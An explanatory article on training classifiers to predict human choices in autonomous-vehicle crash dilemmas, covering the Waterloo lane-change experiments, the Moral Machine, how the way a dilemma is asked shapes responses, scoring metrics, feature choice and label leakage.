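# Training classifiers on human choices in crash dilemmas for autonomous vehicles, and testing how far they generalise

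## The crash dilemma as a prediction problem

A crash dilemma is a scenario in which a collision seems unavoidable and someone must choose who bears the risk. Psychologists and engineers have put such scenarios to drivers, students and website visitors, both to understand how people choose and to guide the design of autonomous vehicles. Some of these researchers train a statistical model on the recorded choices to predict what a person will choose, and suggest that a vehicle could one day use such a model when it cannot avoid hitting somebody.

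For *Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Singh, Murzello and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada showed 204 licensed drivers videos of a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h on a foggy country road. In one video, five pedestrians suddenly step onto a crossing in the car's lane while one pedestrian is crossing in the lane to its left. The participant can press the spacebar to move the car into the left lane, or do nothing and let it carry on straight ahead. Depending on the version, the pedestrians are one, two or three seconds away, or roughly 14, 28 or 42 metres at that speed. The researchers write this configuration as (1-5), meaning one pedestrian in the left lane and five in the car's lane.

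To a machine-learning researcher, each such episode is a row in a table. Three invented participants might produce these rows:

| Pedestrians in left lane | Pedestrians in car's lane | Seconds to collision | Age group | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 65 and over | changed lane |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 18–30 | changed lane |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 65 and over | stayed |

The first four columns are features, the inputs that describe the scenario or the person choosing. The last column is the label, the recorded choice that the model has to predict. With 204 people and 12 scenarios, the Waterloo experiment yields 2,448 rows.

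A classifier is a model that takes the features of a row and returns a label. Most classifiers first compute a probability, say 0.83 for "changed lane", and predict that label if the probability exceeds a threshold, usually one half. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels in the rows as closely as possible.

The recorded features limit how accurately a model can predict these choices. Suppose that 50 older drivers face the (1-5) scenario with two seconds to spare, and that 45 change lanes while 5 stay. If the table holds nothing else about them, their features are identical and the model must make the same prediction for all 50. The best single prediction is "changed lane", which is wrong for five of them. Only further features, not a better algorithm, could distinguish those five from the rest.

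### Why learn from people at all

The scenario descends from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson named in 1976. In Foot's version, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, holds that the driver should steer towards the one. An opponent can reply that steering makes the driver a participant in a death, or that lives cannot be added up in this way. In surveys, about nine in ten respondents choose to sacrifice the one, but a majority disapproves of pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley, even though this would also kill one person to save five. People therefore respond to more than the number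 of victims. Many of the studies call the option that hits fewer people "utilitarian", but "the fewer-harmed choice" is a safer term because it describes what somebody chose without implying why.

Unlike Foot's driver, who decides on the spot, the designers of an autonomous vehicle decide years ahead, whether they mean to or not, because the software will do something when a crash is imminent. The obvious approach is to write rules by hand. *University of Waterloo devises solution to mitigate trolley problem* (Symonds, 2019) describes a rule-based system from the university's engineers. Once a collision is inevitable, the system compares the available options and picks the one with the least serious outcome. Its first rule is to avoid collisions with pedestrians, and it then weighs factors such as relative speeds and angles of collision. Such rules have the advantage that anyone can read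 them and argue with them, but the rule about pedestrians does not settle the (1-5) case, where there are pedestrians in both lanes.

Official guidance has similar gaps. A German ethics commission issued rules for automated driving in 2017. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) points out that these rules put human life above animal life but take no clear position on whether a vehicle may sacrifice a few people to spare many.

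Engineers turn from written rules to models trained on examples for two reasons. First, there are far too many possible crashes to write a rule for each, and a trained model can return an answer for a combination that nobody listed. Second, people don't agree on what the rules should be. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) say that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is arguably the lack of a formal specification of correct ethical principles, and they propose aggregating people's opinions instead.

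Noothigattu and colleagues ask people to compare pairs of outcomes, fit a model of each person's preferences, and merge the individual models into one. When a vehicle meets a dilemma, they use the merged model to work out how the whole population would vote on the options. They reserve this vote for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate an answer.

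Learning from human choices plainly helps with the practical worry, but it is much less clear whether it helps with the disagreement about principles. It replaces the question of what is right with the question of what most people prefer, and somebody still has to argue that this replacement is legitimate.

### Where the choices come from

Two kinds of data set dominate the field. The smaller sets come from driving simulators, virtual-reality headsets and online videos such as Waterloo's. A few dozen to a few hundred people watch a moving scene and have seconds to act. The researchers control what everyone sees, but they use only a handful of scenarios, so any peculiarity of those scenarios affects the labels. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a simulator study, notes that earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether drivers under pressure choose to harm fewer people. It suggests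 that reflexes, such as turning to the right, may partly explain these results when the data come from a single scenario.

In practice, large datasets of these choices come from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their collaborators opened in June 2016. A visitor sees two pictures side by side of an autonomous vehicle about to crash. The vehicle stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and a different group dies in each. The question "What should the self-driving car do?" appears above the pictures, and the visitor clicks on the preferred outcome. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20, which includes a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a dog and a cat. Clicking a button shows a written description of the characters and what happens to them.

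The website presents these dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is entirely random. The program draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, species, and number of characters. It also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. By the time of their article, Awad and colleagues had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Noothigattu and colleagues trained their system on an earlier version of the same data, with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person.

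The two kinds of dataset differ in the number of answers per scenario as well as in size. In the Waterloo data, 204 people answered each scenario, so a reader can look up how many changed lanes in any one of them. The Moral Machine has, on average, fewer than two decisions for each possible scenario. That is too few to show the popular answer to a particular crash, so researchers have to pool millions of different crashes to estimate how much a factor such as the victims' age matters.

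The website achieved its breadth through simplifications. Its visitors were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent any country's population, which matters because preferences differ between countries. The pictures also present every death and every character's identity as certain, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic. Visitors also have no time limit for choosing.

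### How to score a prediction

Suppose that 500 people face the (1-5) scenario, and that researchers know each person's exact age, driving experience and so on. A model with enough internal numbers could store all 500 rows and reproduce every label, but that would not show whether it can predict the choice of a 501st person. The researchers therefore fit the model on 400 rows, the training data, and score it on the remaining 100, the test data. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits so that every row is used for both fitting and testing. With five folds, the researchers divide the 500 rows into five parts of 100 and use each part once as the test data.

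Say that 90 of the 100 people in the test data changed lanes and 10 stayed. The base rate, the share who made the more common choice, is then 0.90. Here is how one imaginary model might do on them:

| | Model predicts "changed lane" | Model predicts "stayed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person changed lane | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Person stayed | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, which here is 86 plus 4 out of 100, or 0.90. A constant classifier, a model that predicts the more common choice for everyone, would also score 0.90, because 90 of the 100 people changed lane. It would do so without having learned anything about who stays. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate. The same 0.90 would be impressive in a scenario that split people evenly, where a constant classifier would score only 0.50.

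Recall and precision are calculated separately for each class. Recall is the share of a class's true cases that the model identifies. Ten people stayed and the model identified four of them, so its recall for "stayed" is 0.40. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right. The model predicted "stayed" eight times and was right four times, so its precision is 0.50. For "changed lane", recall is 86 out of 90, or 0.96, and precision is 86 out of 92, or 0.93. The constant classifier has a recall of 1 for "changed lane" and 0 for "stayed", which shows that it always predicts "changed lane".

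The remaining score, AUC ("area under the curve"), uses the model's probabilities and does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. For example, a model might give probabilities of changing lanes of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three people who changed, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two who stayed. There are six pairs of one changer and one stayer, and the changer has the higher probability in all except the pair with 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUC is five sixths, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does a model that assigns everyone the same probability, because a tie counts as half.

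### Three claims that need separate evidence

Researchers can easily conclude too much from a good score. The most modest claim is that the model predicts choices in this experiment, with the same scenarios, the same way of answering and the same sort of participants. Test data from the experiment can establish this if the model beats the constant classifier by more than chance would explain.

A larger claim is that the model predicts choices by other people in other scenarios. The Waterloo participants were either 18 to 30 years old or at least 65, so the data include nobody in middle age. Participants could swerve only to the left, and they never saw two pedestrians against three, or a cyclist. These gaps may not matter, but establishing that would require testing the model on choices from other people in other scenarios, ideally in conditions closer to a real road, rather than on more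 data of the same kind.

A classifier's accuracy is not direct evidence that a vehicle ought to act on its predictions. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, were more likely to spare young characters than old ones by 49 percentage points, averaged over everything else in the pictures. This was one of the strongest preferences in the data. The German commission's rules prohibit any distinction by age, so a vehicle that acted on perfect predictions of the visitors' choices would violate those rules. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who reject the public's preference for sparing the young will have to explain why, but they do not say that policymakers should adopt it.

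The probability that people choose to save one life over another does not measure how much either life is worth. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a similar project on kidney patients. If people prefer the young patient to the old one with probability 0.9, that does not mean society values the young patient nine times as highly.

The abstract of the Waterloo article moves between the three claims. Singh, Murzello and colleagues report AUC values of 0.82 to 0.96 for their preferred model and a validation accuracy approaching 0.8, "underscoring its potential for reliable real-world AV deployment", and conclude that the model can prioritise human safety. The scores come from cross-validation on the experiment's 12 scenarios, so at best they support the modest claim. They do not show that the model can prioritise human safety, because the same algorithm could have learned to predict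 participants' choices just as accurately if most of them had steered into the larger group.

The group's other articles also link their findings to decision algorithms, with varying caution. Singh, Yahoodik and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical decision-making in older drivers during critical driving situations*, say only that their findings may inform the development of such algorithms. In a follow-up on predicting the choices, *An investigation of supervised machine learning models for predicting drivers' ethical decisions*, Singh, Murzello and colleagues (2025) present their results as a contribution to "personalized decision-making algorithms" for vehicles. Justifying personalized algorithms would require a further argument that a car should choose whom to hit according to who owns it or rides in it.

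## Collecting the choices, and what each recorded choice means

The Waterloo researchers recruited 290 people in North America through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants watched the videos online because Covid-19 restrictions ruled out a laboratory. According to *Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving*, they had to imagine operating a car that could keep its lane and speed but could not avoid unexpected obstacles. They were to press the spacebar to override the car if they thought a manoeuvre was necessary, and otherwise leave the key alone.

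Each video lasts 30 seconds. A warning sign comes into view five seconds before the crossing, the pedestrians suddenly appear, and the video freezes before the car hits anyone. Pressing the spacebar ends the trial and starts the next one. The 12 scenarios combine three times to collision with four configurations:

| Configuration | If the participant presses the spacebar | If the participant does nothing |
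|---|---|---|
| (0-5) | the car hits nobody | the car hits five |
| (1-5) | the car hits one | the car hits five |
| (5-0) | the car hits five | the car hits nobody |
| (5-1) | the car hits five | the car hits one |

Every participant saw all 12 videos in random order, mixed with four catch trials, which were videos without pedestrians. A participant who pressed the spacebar in a catch trial was probably not watching or had misunderstood the task. The researchers excluded 86 people, or 30% of those recruited, and kept 102 drivers aged 18 to 30 and 102 aged 65 or over. The younger group included 64 women and the older group 43, so any difference found in a simple comparison of the age groups could partly reflect gender.

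### How many people changed lanes

In their article on older drivers, Singh and colleagues report that participants were more likely to change lanes when the pedestrians were in the car's own lane, and that age and time to collision also affected the choice. The abstract is inconsistent about whether younger or older participants changed lanes more often, with a different answer in each of two consecutive sentences. The group has put its processed data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so anyone can settle this by counting the keypresses.

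The tables in the classification article also allow a rough estimate of the choice rates. Its simplest model, a logistic regression, has an average recall of 0.50 in most scenarios. A constant classifier gets exactly this score, the average of 1 and 0, and its accuracy is the share of people in the test data who made the choice it predicts. Reading the accuracies this way gives these estimates of the share who changed lanes:

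| Configuration | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0-5) | 92% | 84% | unclear |
| (1-5) | 84% | 90% | unclear |
| (5-0) | about half | about half | about half |
| (5-1) | about half | about half | about half |

Two cells are unclear because the printed accuracies and error rates contradict each other. In three of the "about half" cells, the model nearly always made the same prediction, but not every time, and the estimate comes from its scores taken together.

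These numbers are provisional. Each comes from roughly 62 people in the test data, so the even splits have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The article is also inconsistent. Its counts for AdaBoost, the preferred model, imply that more than half of the test participants stayed in their lane in the one-second (0-5) scenario, whereas the logistic regression implies that 8% did. Only the raw data can show which is wrong.

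### What doing nothing can mean

The experiment records "stayed" whenever a participant does not press the key, whether the participant decided to stay, was still deciding when the video froze, or was looking at a phone. The researchers measured response times only for keypresses, so the timing cannot separate a quick decision to stay from a failure to decide.

This should matter most when the pedestrians are one second away. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel*, cite research in which 85% of drivers respond within 1.4 seconds to a hazard that comes into view, and 95% within 1.7 seconds. Many people should therefore run out of time at one second and be labelled "stayed", but the estimates above show no such pattern. Presses after the video froze may still have counted, which the classification article does not specify, or the warning sign may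 have given people time to get a finger ready.

According to the article, the checks excluded people who responded when no pedestrian was present and people who failed by "not responding during video trials". The first rule is sensible, but the second is risky because not responding is one of the two permitted answers. It can't distinguish someone who never presses the spacebar because they think it wrong to steer a car into a person from someone who has stopped taking part.

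The article does not report how many of the 86 people broke each rule, so the effect of the second rule is unknown, but it could be large. If 90% of the 204 remaining participants changed lanes in the two-second (1-5) scenario, that is about 184 people. If all 86 excluded people had deliberately stayed in their lane, the true share would be 184 out of 290, or 63%. This is an extreme case, since many of the 86 were surely inattentive. But a base rate that could lie anywhere between 63% and 90% is weak support for claims about what drivers prefer.

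### Leaving an empty lane

Scenarios (0-5) and (5-0) are not dilemmas, because the car can avoid hitting anyone. They help check the other labels, since no ethical theory recommends leaving an empty lane to drive into five people. If the estimates are right, about half of the participants in (5-0) made that choice.

The classification article attributes the logistic regression's poor scores in such scenarios to their complexity. That is hard to accept for (5-0), where a participant can do nothing and harm no one. One simpler explanation is that people press the only key they have as soon as they see a pedestrian, particularly after reading that the car cannot avoid obstacles by itself. They may misjudge the lane in the fog. Some may expect the five pedestrians, who are walking across the road, to have reached the car's lane by the time it arrives. Or the researchers may have miscoded the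 choices.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of video supports the idea of a hasty keypress. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, Yahoodik, Samuel and Yamani (2021) showed such videos to 61 people. Participants mostly avoided the group of five, but they were more likely to veer into it when the pedestrians appeared one second before impact than when the pedestrians appeared earlier.

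A crude calculation shows how many labels this could affect. Suppose each participant in the two-second scenarios does one of three things: press the key whenever pedestrians appear, do nothing, or look where the five are and avoid them. In (5-0), only those who press regardless will change lanes, so they must make up about half of the sample. In (0-5), those who look will change lanes too, which brings the total to 84%. So about a third of the sample look, and the remaining 16% do nothing. Real people are less consistent, but on these figures most of the labels would contain no information about where the participant thought the car should go.

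Comparing (0-5) with (1-5) isolates the dilemma, because the only difference is the single pedestrian in the left lane. If participants gave weight to that person's life, some of those who change lanes in (0-5) should stay in (1-5). The estimated share who change lanes falls by 8 points at one second and rises by 6 points at two seconds, and chance could easily produce either difference. Nearly everyone may have judged that hitting one person is better than hitting five, or many may not have noticed the single pedestrian. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore learn who changes lanes to avoid a crowd rather than who would sacrifice one person for five.

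### How the way of asking changes the answer

Samuel and colleagues put 32 drivers in a full-size car surrounded by projection screens. All of them met five pedestrians in their own lane, and sixteen also met one coming from the left. A bend and fog hid the crossing until two seconds before impact, and at 45 miles per hour the drivers could not stop in time. Shortly before, the screens had gone black five times for two seconds each, to imitate repeated glances at something inside the car.

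In the dilemma, only 43% of the drivers (seven of 16, 95% confidence interval 20% to 69%) made the choice that harmed fewer people. When the left lane was empty, 62.5% (ten of 16) avoided the group of five.

Samuel and colleagues compare both results with an earlier virtual-reality trolley experiment, in which 89% of participants sacrificed one person to save five. They conclude that two seconds is too short for drivers to make the choice they would make with more time. But none of their drivers had more time, and the earlier experiment differed in many other ways. A better comparison is between their two groups. Six of the 16 drivers who could have steered into an empty lane hit five people instead, presumably because they froze, didn't see the alternative or reacted too late. Most of the nine drivers who hit the five in the dilemma may have done so for the same reasons. The groups differed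 by only three drivers, which is well within chance.

Some drivers may also have gone straight on because the researchers had told them all to stay in the right lane. The researchers did not measure steering or braking, so they could not distinguish a driver who turned the wheel too late from one who never meant to turn. In a questionnaire afterwards, drivers in the dilemma rated how strongly they agreed that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible. On a five-point scale, the average was 4.43 among those who had hit one pedestrian and 4.0 among those who had hit five, a difference that was not statistically significant.

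The Waterloo classification article cites this experiment as evidence that its own simulated scenarios are valid. Yet in the closest Waterloo scenario, (1-5) with two seconds to spare, an estimated 90% of participants changed lanes, more than twice the share in the simulator. It is unclear which figure is closer to behaviour on a road, because the experiments differed in several ways. The simulator drivers used a steering wheel, had been told to stay in their lane, and each faced one unexpected event. The Waterloo participants pressed a single key, saw one scenario after another, and knew that their job was to override the car when necessary.

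The direction of the swerve also affects what people choose. In the simulator study *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, 31 students faced an oncoming bus and truck, one of which pulled out in front of them. They chose the option that harmed fewer people 80% of the time when it meant swerving right, but only 40% of the time when it meant swerving left. With only one of these layouts, the study could have reported either that most people choose to limit the harm or that most do not, depending on the layout. The recorded choice can also depend on a coding rule, because the researchers counted any turn of the steering wheel of less than 25 degrees as going straight.

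#### Time and perspective

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that tested the wording and timing of the question more systematically. In pictures adapted from the Moral Machine, the car must kill either a pedestrian or its own passenger, and the participant clicks on the outcome the car should bring about. In the basic online version, one group had five seconds to answer and another had 30. Some participants imagined being the pedestrian, some the passenger, and some an observer.

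With one life on each side, 21.5% of people in the five-second group sacrificed the pedestrian, against 36.5% in the 30-second group. The third study put a second passenger in the car, so that sacrificing the pedestrian became the fewer-harmed choice. These are the shares who made it:

| Imagined role | Five seconds to answer | 30 seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 28.8% | 50.0% |
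| Observer | 26.4% | 42.2% |

The dilemma is the same in all six cells. A researcher who collected answers only from hurried people in the pedestrian's role would train a classifier on data in which almost nobody makes the choice that harms fewer people. Most people in that role do make that choice when they have time to think.

The size of this effect is less certain than the table suggests. The survey software let people exceed the time limit, so Frank and colleagues removed anyone in the five-second group who took more than seven seconds, and anyone in the 30-second group who took less than seven. In the third study, these exclusions reduced the sample from 393 people to 286, or fewer than 50 per cell. They also left only people who chose to answer slowly in the right-hand column. These people may differ from quick responders in other ways, so random assignment no longer fully protects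 the comparison.

The seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, avoided this problem. If any of the 128 participants ran out of time on a dilemma, the program showed it again later until they answered. Each participant judged 28 dilemmas from all three perspectives, making 84 decisions, and the researchers excluded nobody. Participants in the observer's role sacrificed the pedestrian in 39% of fast decisions and 50% of slow ones. Those in the passenger's role did so in 55% of fast decisions and 58% of slow ones.

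Frank and colleagues express the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the share who sacrifice the pedestrian divided by the share who do not. Time pressure multiplied these odds by 0.37 in the third study and by 0.71 in the laboratory. The dilemmas and participants also differed between the two, so the exclusions may not explain the whole gap. In the laboratory, imagining oneself as the passenger instead of the pedestrian multiplied the odds by 2.87, a much larger effect than that of time pressure.

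Small details of a picture can greatly change people's choices. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger of a driverless car from the front seat to the back, the share of participants in the passenger's role who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18% to 45%. Participants may have held a person in the "driver's" seat responsible even though the car was driving itself.

In the sixth study, showing the pedestrian crossing at a red light made people less willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They later realised that participants could have taken the red light to be the car's. After they redrew the lights for the laboratory study, crossing on red multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 3.63. A classifier trained on the first version could have learned to give jaywalkers extra protection, and measuring its accuracy on test data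 from the same pictures would not have revealed the error.

#### Defaults

The Waterloo experiment counts doing nothing as a choice, whereas Frank and colleagues required everyone to click on one of two outcomes. This allowed them to test whether people favour the path the car is already on. In their first study the car was heading for the pedestrian, and in the second it was heading for a barrier that would kill the passenger. Changing the car's path did not significantly affect people's choices, and neither did a similar change in the laboratory.

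The evidence is mixed. In a University of Edinburgh thesis, Miles asked people whether they would stay in their lane or swerve. They were 1.32 times more likely to stay when they had only seven seconds to answer.

Outside driving, what happens when people do nothing can change the results considerably. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of people ended up as donors when that was the default and 42% when it was not. Among people who had to make an active choice, 79% agreed to donate. Counting everyone who kept the non-donor default as a refusal would have understated willingness to donate by 37 percentage points. "Stayed" in the Waterloo data could contain the same kind of error, though nobody has measured its size.

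### A procedure for collecting choices

Most of these problems are cheap to fix before the data collection begins. The first change is to give participants two keys, one for "left" and one for "straight on", and to swap the keys for half of the participants so that a preference for one hand does not look like a preference for one lane. If a participant presses neither key, the simulated car still goes straight on, but the researchers record "no answer" instead of "stayed". They also record the time of every keypress, counted from the moment the pedestrians appear. Three invented rows from such a log might look like this:

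| Scenario | Showing | Key | Seconds after pedestrians appear | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1-5), 2 seconds | first | left | 0.9 | changed lane |
| (1-5), 2 seconds | repeat | straight on | 1.4 | stayed |
| (5-1), 2 seconds | first | none | – | no answer |

The Waterloo experiment would have put the last two rows in the same category. A key for going straight on makes the task less like driving, because a real car has no such key, but a keyboard experiment is already a poor measure of driving. Researchers need steering and braking traces from a simulator to learn what people would do at the wheel, but to learn what people would choose, they need to be sure that people made a choice.

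Showing an unanswered dilemma again, as Frank and colleagues did in their laboratory, fills the gap in the table, but the second answer is no longer a snap decision because the participant has already seen the scene. The log should keep the original "no answer" and mark the later answer as a second attempt. How often people fail to answer at each time to collision is also a useful result. If 5% fail at three seconds and 40% at one second, the one-second data reflect reaction times more than preferences.

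Researchers should also show each participant a few of the scenarios twice, well apart in the session. The Waterloo participants saw each scenario only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same answer again. Repeating four videos would have added about two minutes.

How consistently people answer limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a scenario divides people evenly, and each person has a preferred answer but gives it only 80% of the time. The chance of a person giving the same answer twice is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. So under these assumptions, if 68% of people repeat their answer, even a model that always predicted each person's preferred answer could not be expected to exceed 80% accuracy. Repeating a question is most informative when the scenario divides people, because if 90% choose to change lanes, answers given at random at that rate would match 82%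 of the time.

Some scenarios at each time to collision need a harmless option, as in the Waterloo design, and that option should be in the car's own lane as often as in the other. The published results should include how many people failed these checks, broken down by time to collision and age group. It is better to analyse the choices both with and without these people than to exclude them, because excluding a quarter or more of the sample can shift the base rate by more than the effects under study. Any result that appears in only one of the two analyses should be treated with suspicion.

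Finally, asking "How many people were in each lane?" after some of the videos would show whether the participant had seen the dilemma. If someone presses "left" in (1-5) but reports that the left lane was empty, they have made a choice in (0-5), and the features in their row describe a scene they did not see.

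## Choosing the features

Once researchers have their labels, they choose the classifier's input features, which fall into three groups. Scenario features describe the crash, such as how many people are in each lane and how soon the car will hit them. Victim features describe the people or animals at risk. Chooser features describe the person making the choice. Age can be confusing because it can belong to either of the last two groups. The Waterloo data record the ages of the drivers who chose, while the Moral Machine's pictures vary the ages of the victims.

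| Feature | What a model can learn from it | Could a vehicle know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in each lane | How strongly people avoid the larger group | Yes, with some error |
| Time to collision | How choices change under time pressure | Yes, from speed and distance |
| Legality of crossing | Whether people protect jaywalkers less | If it can detect the signal |
| Victims' age, sex or species | Whom people prefer to spare | As a guess |
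| Victims' occupation or criminal record | Whom people prefer to spare | No |
| Age and gender of the person choosing | How groups of people differ | If that person has registered with the vehicle |
| Trust in automation of the person choosing | Who leaves an automated car alone | If that person has filled in a questionnaire |

*Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* suggests adding environmental conditions and pedestrian behaviour as features in future work, but the existing videos cannot supply them. A model can learn only from features that vary, and all 12 scenarios have the same fog and the same speed.

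How researchers encode a feature also matters. If they enter (1-5) as a category, the model has no basis for predicting choices in (2-3), a category absent from the training data. If they enter two numbers, one for each lane, it can make a prediction, though only a test on new scenarios would show whether that prediction is accurate. Some features are redundant. The article's list of possible predictors includes both the configuration and whether there are pedestrians in the opposite lane, which the configuration already specifies.

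The Moral Machine data give an idea of how much each kind of feature contributes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, took 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted a series of models to 80% of the data and scored them on the rest:

| What the model takes into account | Accuracy | AUC |
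|---|---|---|
| Characters, all with the same weight | 0.571 | 0.616 |
| Characters, with one weight for humans and one for animals | 0.630 | 0.702 |
| Characters, with a separate weight for each of the 20 types | 0.732 | 0.780 |
| The same, plus swerving and legality of crossing | 0.763 | 0.826 |
| The same information, in a neural network | 0.774 | 0.845 |

The neural network builds its own combinations of the inputs. Predictions that treat every character alike are little more accurate than a coin toss. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to numbers, because only two of the 13 dilemmas in a session were designed to contrast a larger group with a smaller one. Most of the accuracy comes from knowing who the characters are, which would also be the hardest thing for a real vehicle to determine.

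### Four possible inputs

The Waterloo pedestrians have no identities, so any differences between participants facing the same video must come from the participants themselves. The researchers set out to include age and gender for this reason. They also report a separate score for each of the 12 scenarios, and within one scenario the configuration and the time to collision are the same for everybody. If age group and gender are the only personal features, the model has just four possible inputs. (The article's list of predictors mentions age group but not gender, which would leave two.)

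Here is an invented scenario. The group sizes are those of the Waterloo sample, but the choices are made up:

| Group | Changed lane | Stayed | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–30 | 22 | 16 | changed lane | 22 |
| Women aged 18–30 | 38 | 26 | changed lane | 38 |
| Men aged 65 and over | 25 | 34 | stayed | 34 |
| Women aged 65 and over | 20 | 23 | stayed | 23 |
| Total | 105 | 99 | | 117 |

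A model must give identical rows the same prediction, so no algorithm can be more accurate on these rows than this table of majorities. The table gets 117 out of 204 right, or 57%, compared with 51% for a constant classifier. Ranking the four groups by the share who changed lanes gives the best possible AUC, 0.58.

Fitting one model to all 12 scenarios would not raise the limit. The model would have more rows to learn from, but on any single scenario it would still have only four inputs that distinguish one person from another.

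The limit would be higher if the groups behaved very differently. In the one-second (5-1) scenario, where roughly half of the participants seem to have changed lanes, the classification article reports an accuracy of 0.86 for AdaBoost. Four inputs could give that accuracy only if about 86% of people chose the same way as the majority of their own group, while the sample as a whole split about evenly. A logistic regression would easily have found a simple division, such as nearly all the younger drivers changing lanes and nearly all the older ones staying, but its accuracy in this scenario was only 0.58. It would have missed the division only if the choice depended on an odd combination of inputs, such as young men and older women choosing one way and everyone else the other. It seems more likely that AdaBoost had additional features or that something is wrong with the score.

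Age and gender are even less useful when most people make the same choice. If 90% of the 204 participants change lanes, about 20 stay. The smallest group, young men, has 38 members, so "stayed" could be the majority choice in any group only if practically all of those 20 were young men. Otherwise, the best four-row table predicts "changed lane" in every row, which makes it identical to the constant classifier.

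Adding features raises the limit, but some of the increase doesn't carry over to new people. Suppose the researchers replace the two age groups with exact ages. With 13 possible ages in the younger group, perhaps 20 in the older group, and two genders, there are 66 combinations for 204 people, or about three people each. If everybody chose by tossing a coin, the majority choice in a group of three would match all three people a quarter of the time and two of them otherwise. A table of majorities would therefore be right for 75% of the rows, but for only half of new people.

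### A column that gives the answer away

One column in the Waterloo data could take a model past any of these limits. Response times, counted from the start of the video, exist only for participants who pressed the spacebar, as in these three invented rows:

| Configuration | Age group | Response time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1-5) | 18–30 | 28.6 seconds | changed lane |
| (1-5) | 65 and over | – | stayed |
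| (5-1) | 65 and over | 29.3 seconds | changed lane |

Every row with a response time has the label "changed lane", and every row without one has the label "stayed". A model with access to this column can predict every label correctly without using any information about the pedestrians. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that the model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in use. Cross-validation does not expose the problem, because the test rows contain the same column.

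Filling in the blanks does not help either. Many programs reject empty cells, so an analyst might enter zero or the column average. No real keypress has a response time of zero, and the average would be the same number in every "stayed" row. A decision tree, which sorts rows by whether a feature is above or below some value, can pick out either value.

There is no evidence that the Waterloo researchers made this mistake. The classification article treats response time, like the choice, as an outcome and does not list it among the predictors. However, it says only that the predictors "can include" the listed factors, so readers would need the code or the exact input table to be sure. Other columns could also reveal the choice, though less obviously. A keypress ended the trial, so the trial's length or the next trial's start time would give the choice away.

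A better experiment could record a response time for both options, but the feature would still be useless in a vehicle, which has to act before anyone has responded. Researchers can catch most leaks with two checks. They can fit a model to each column alone and investigate any column that predicts the label almost perfectly. They can then check whether each remaining column's value would exist when the vehicle must decide.

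### Trust, distraction and the empty car

In their 2025 follow-up, which had the same design and number of participants, Singh and colleagues considered more features than age and gender. They report that a principal component analysis identified age, distraction and trust in automation as the key factors influencing decisions. They also trained several classifiers and found that Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, performed strongly at the different time pressures.

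Principal component analysis is weak evidence about what influences a decision. It replaces a set of correlated features with fewer combined scores that keep as much of the variation between people as possible. If older participants also tended to be less trusting and less distracted, one combined score could capture much of the variation in all three. The analysis usually uses only the features, not the participants' choices, so it can show that participants differ in age and trust but not that either affects what they choose. Age was also likely to stand out because the researchers recruited two groups at least 35 years apart in age.

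An analysis of feature importance, which measures how heavily a classifier relies on each feature, also pointed to age and trust. Singh and colleagues then plotted how the predicted choice changes as the two vary together. These results are more relevant because they involve the choices. But a classifier will rely on trust whether trust affects people's choices or is only correlated with something else that does.

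Trust may also predict the label for a reason unrelated to ethics. Participants who trust automated cars may do nothing because they expect the car to cope, whatever the instructions say, and distracted participants may do nothing because they haven't noticed the pedestrians. If so, trust and distraction help predict who will fail to intervene, which isn't useful for a vehicle with nobody on board who could intervene.

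It is unclear how a vehicle would use a trust score in any case. It could ask its owner to fill in a questionnaire, then steer differently depending on whether the owner trusts automation. Even if the law allowed this, someone would have to justify to pedestrians why the owner's attitude to automation should affect which lane the car enters. The car would also have no score to use when it was empty or carrying a stranger.

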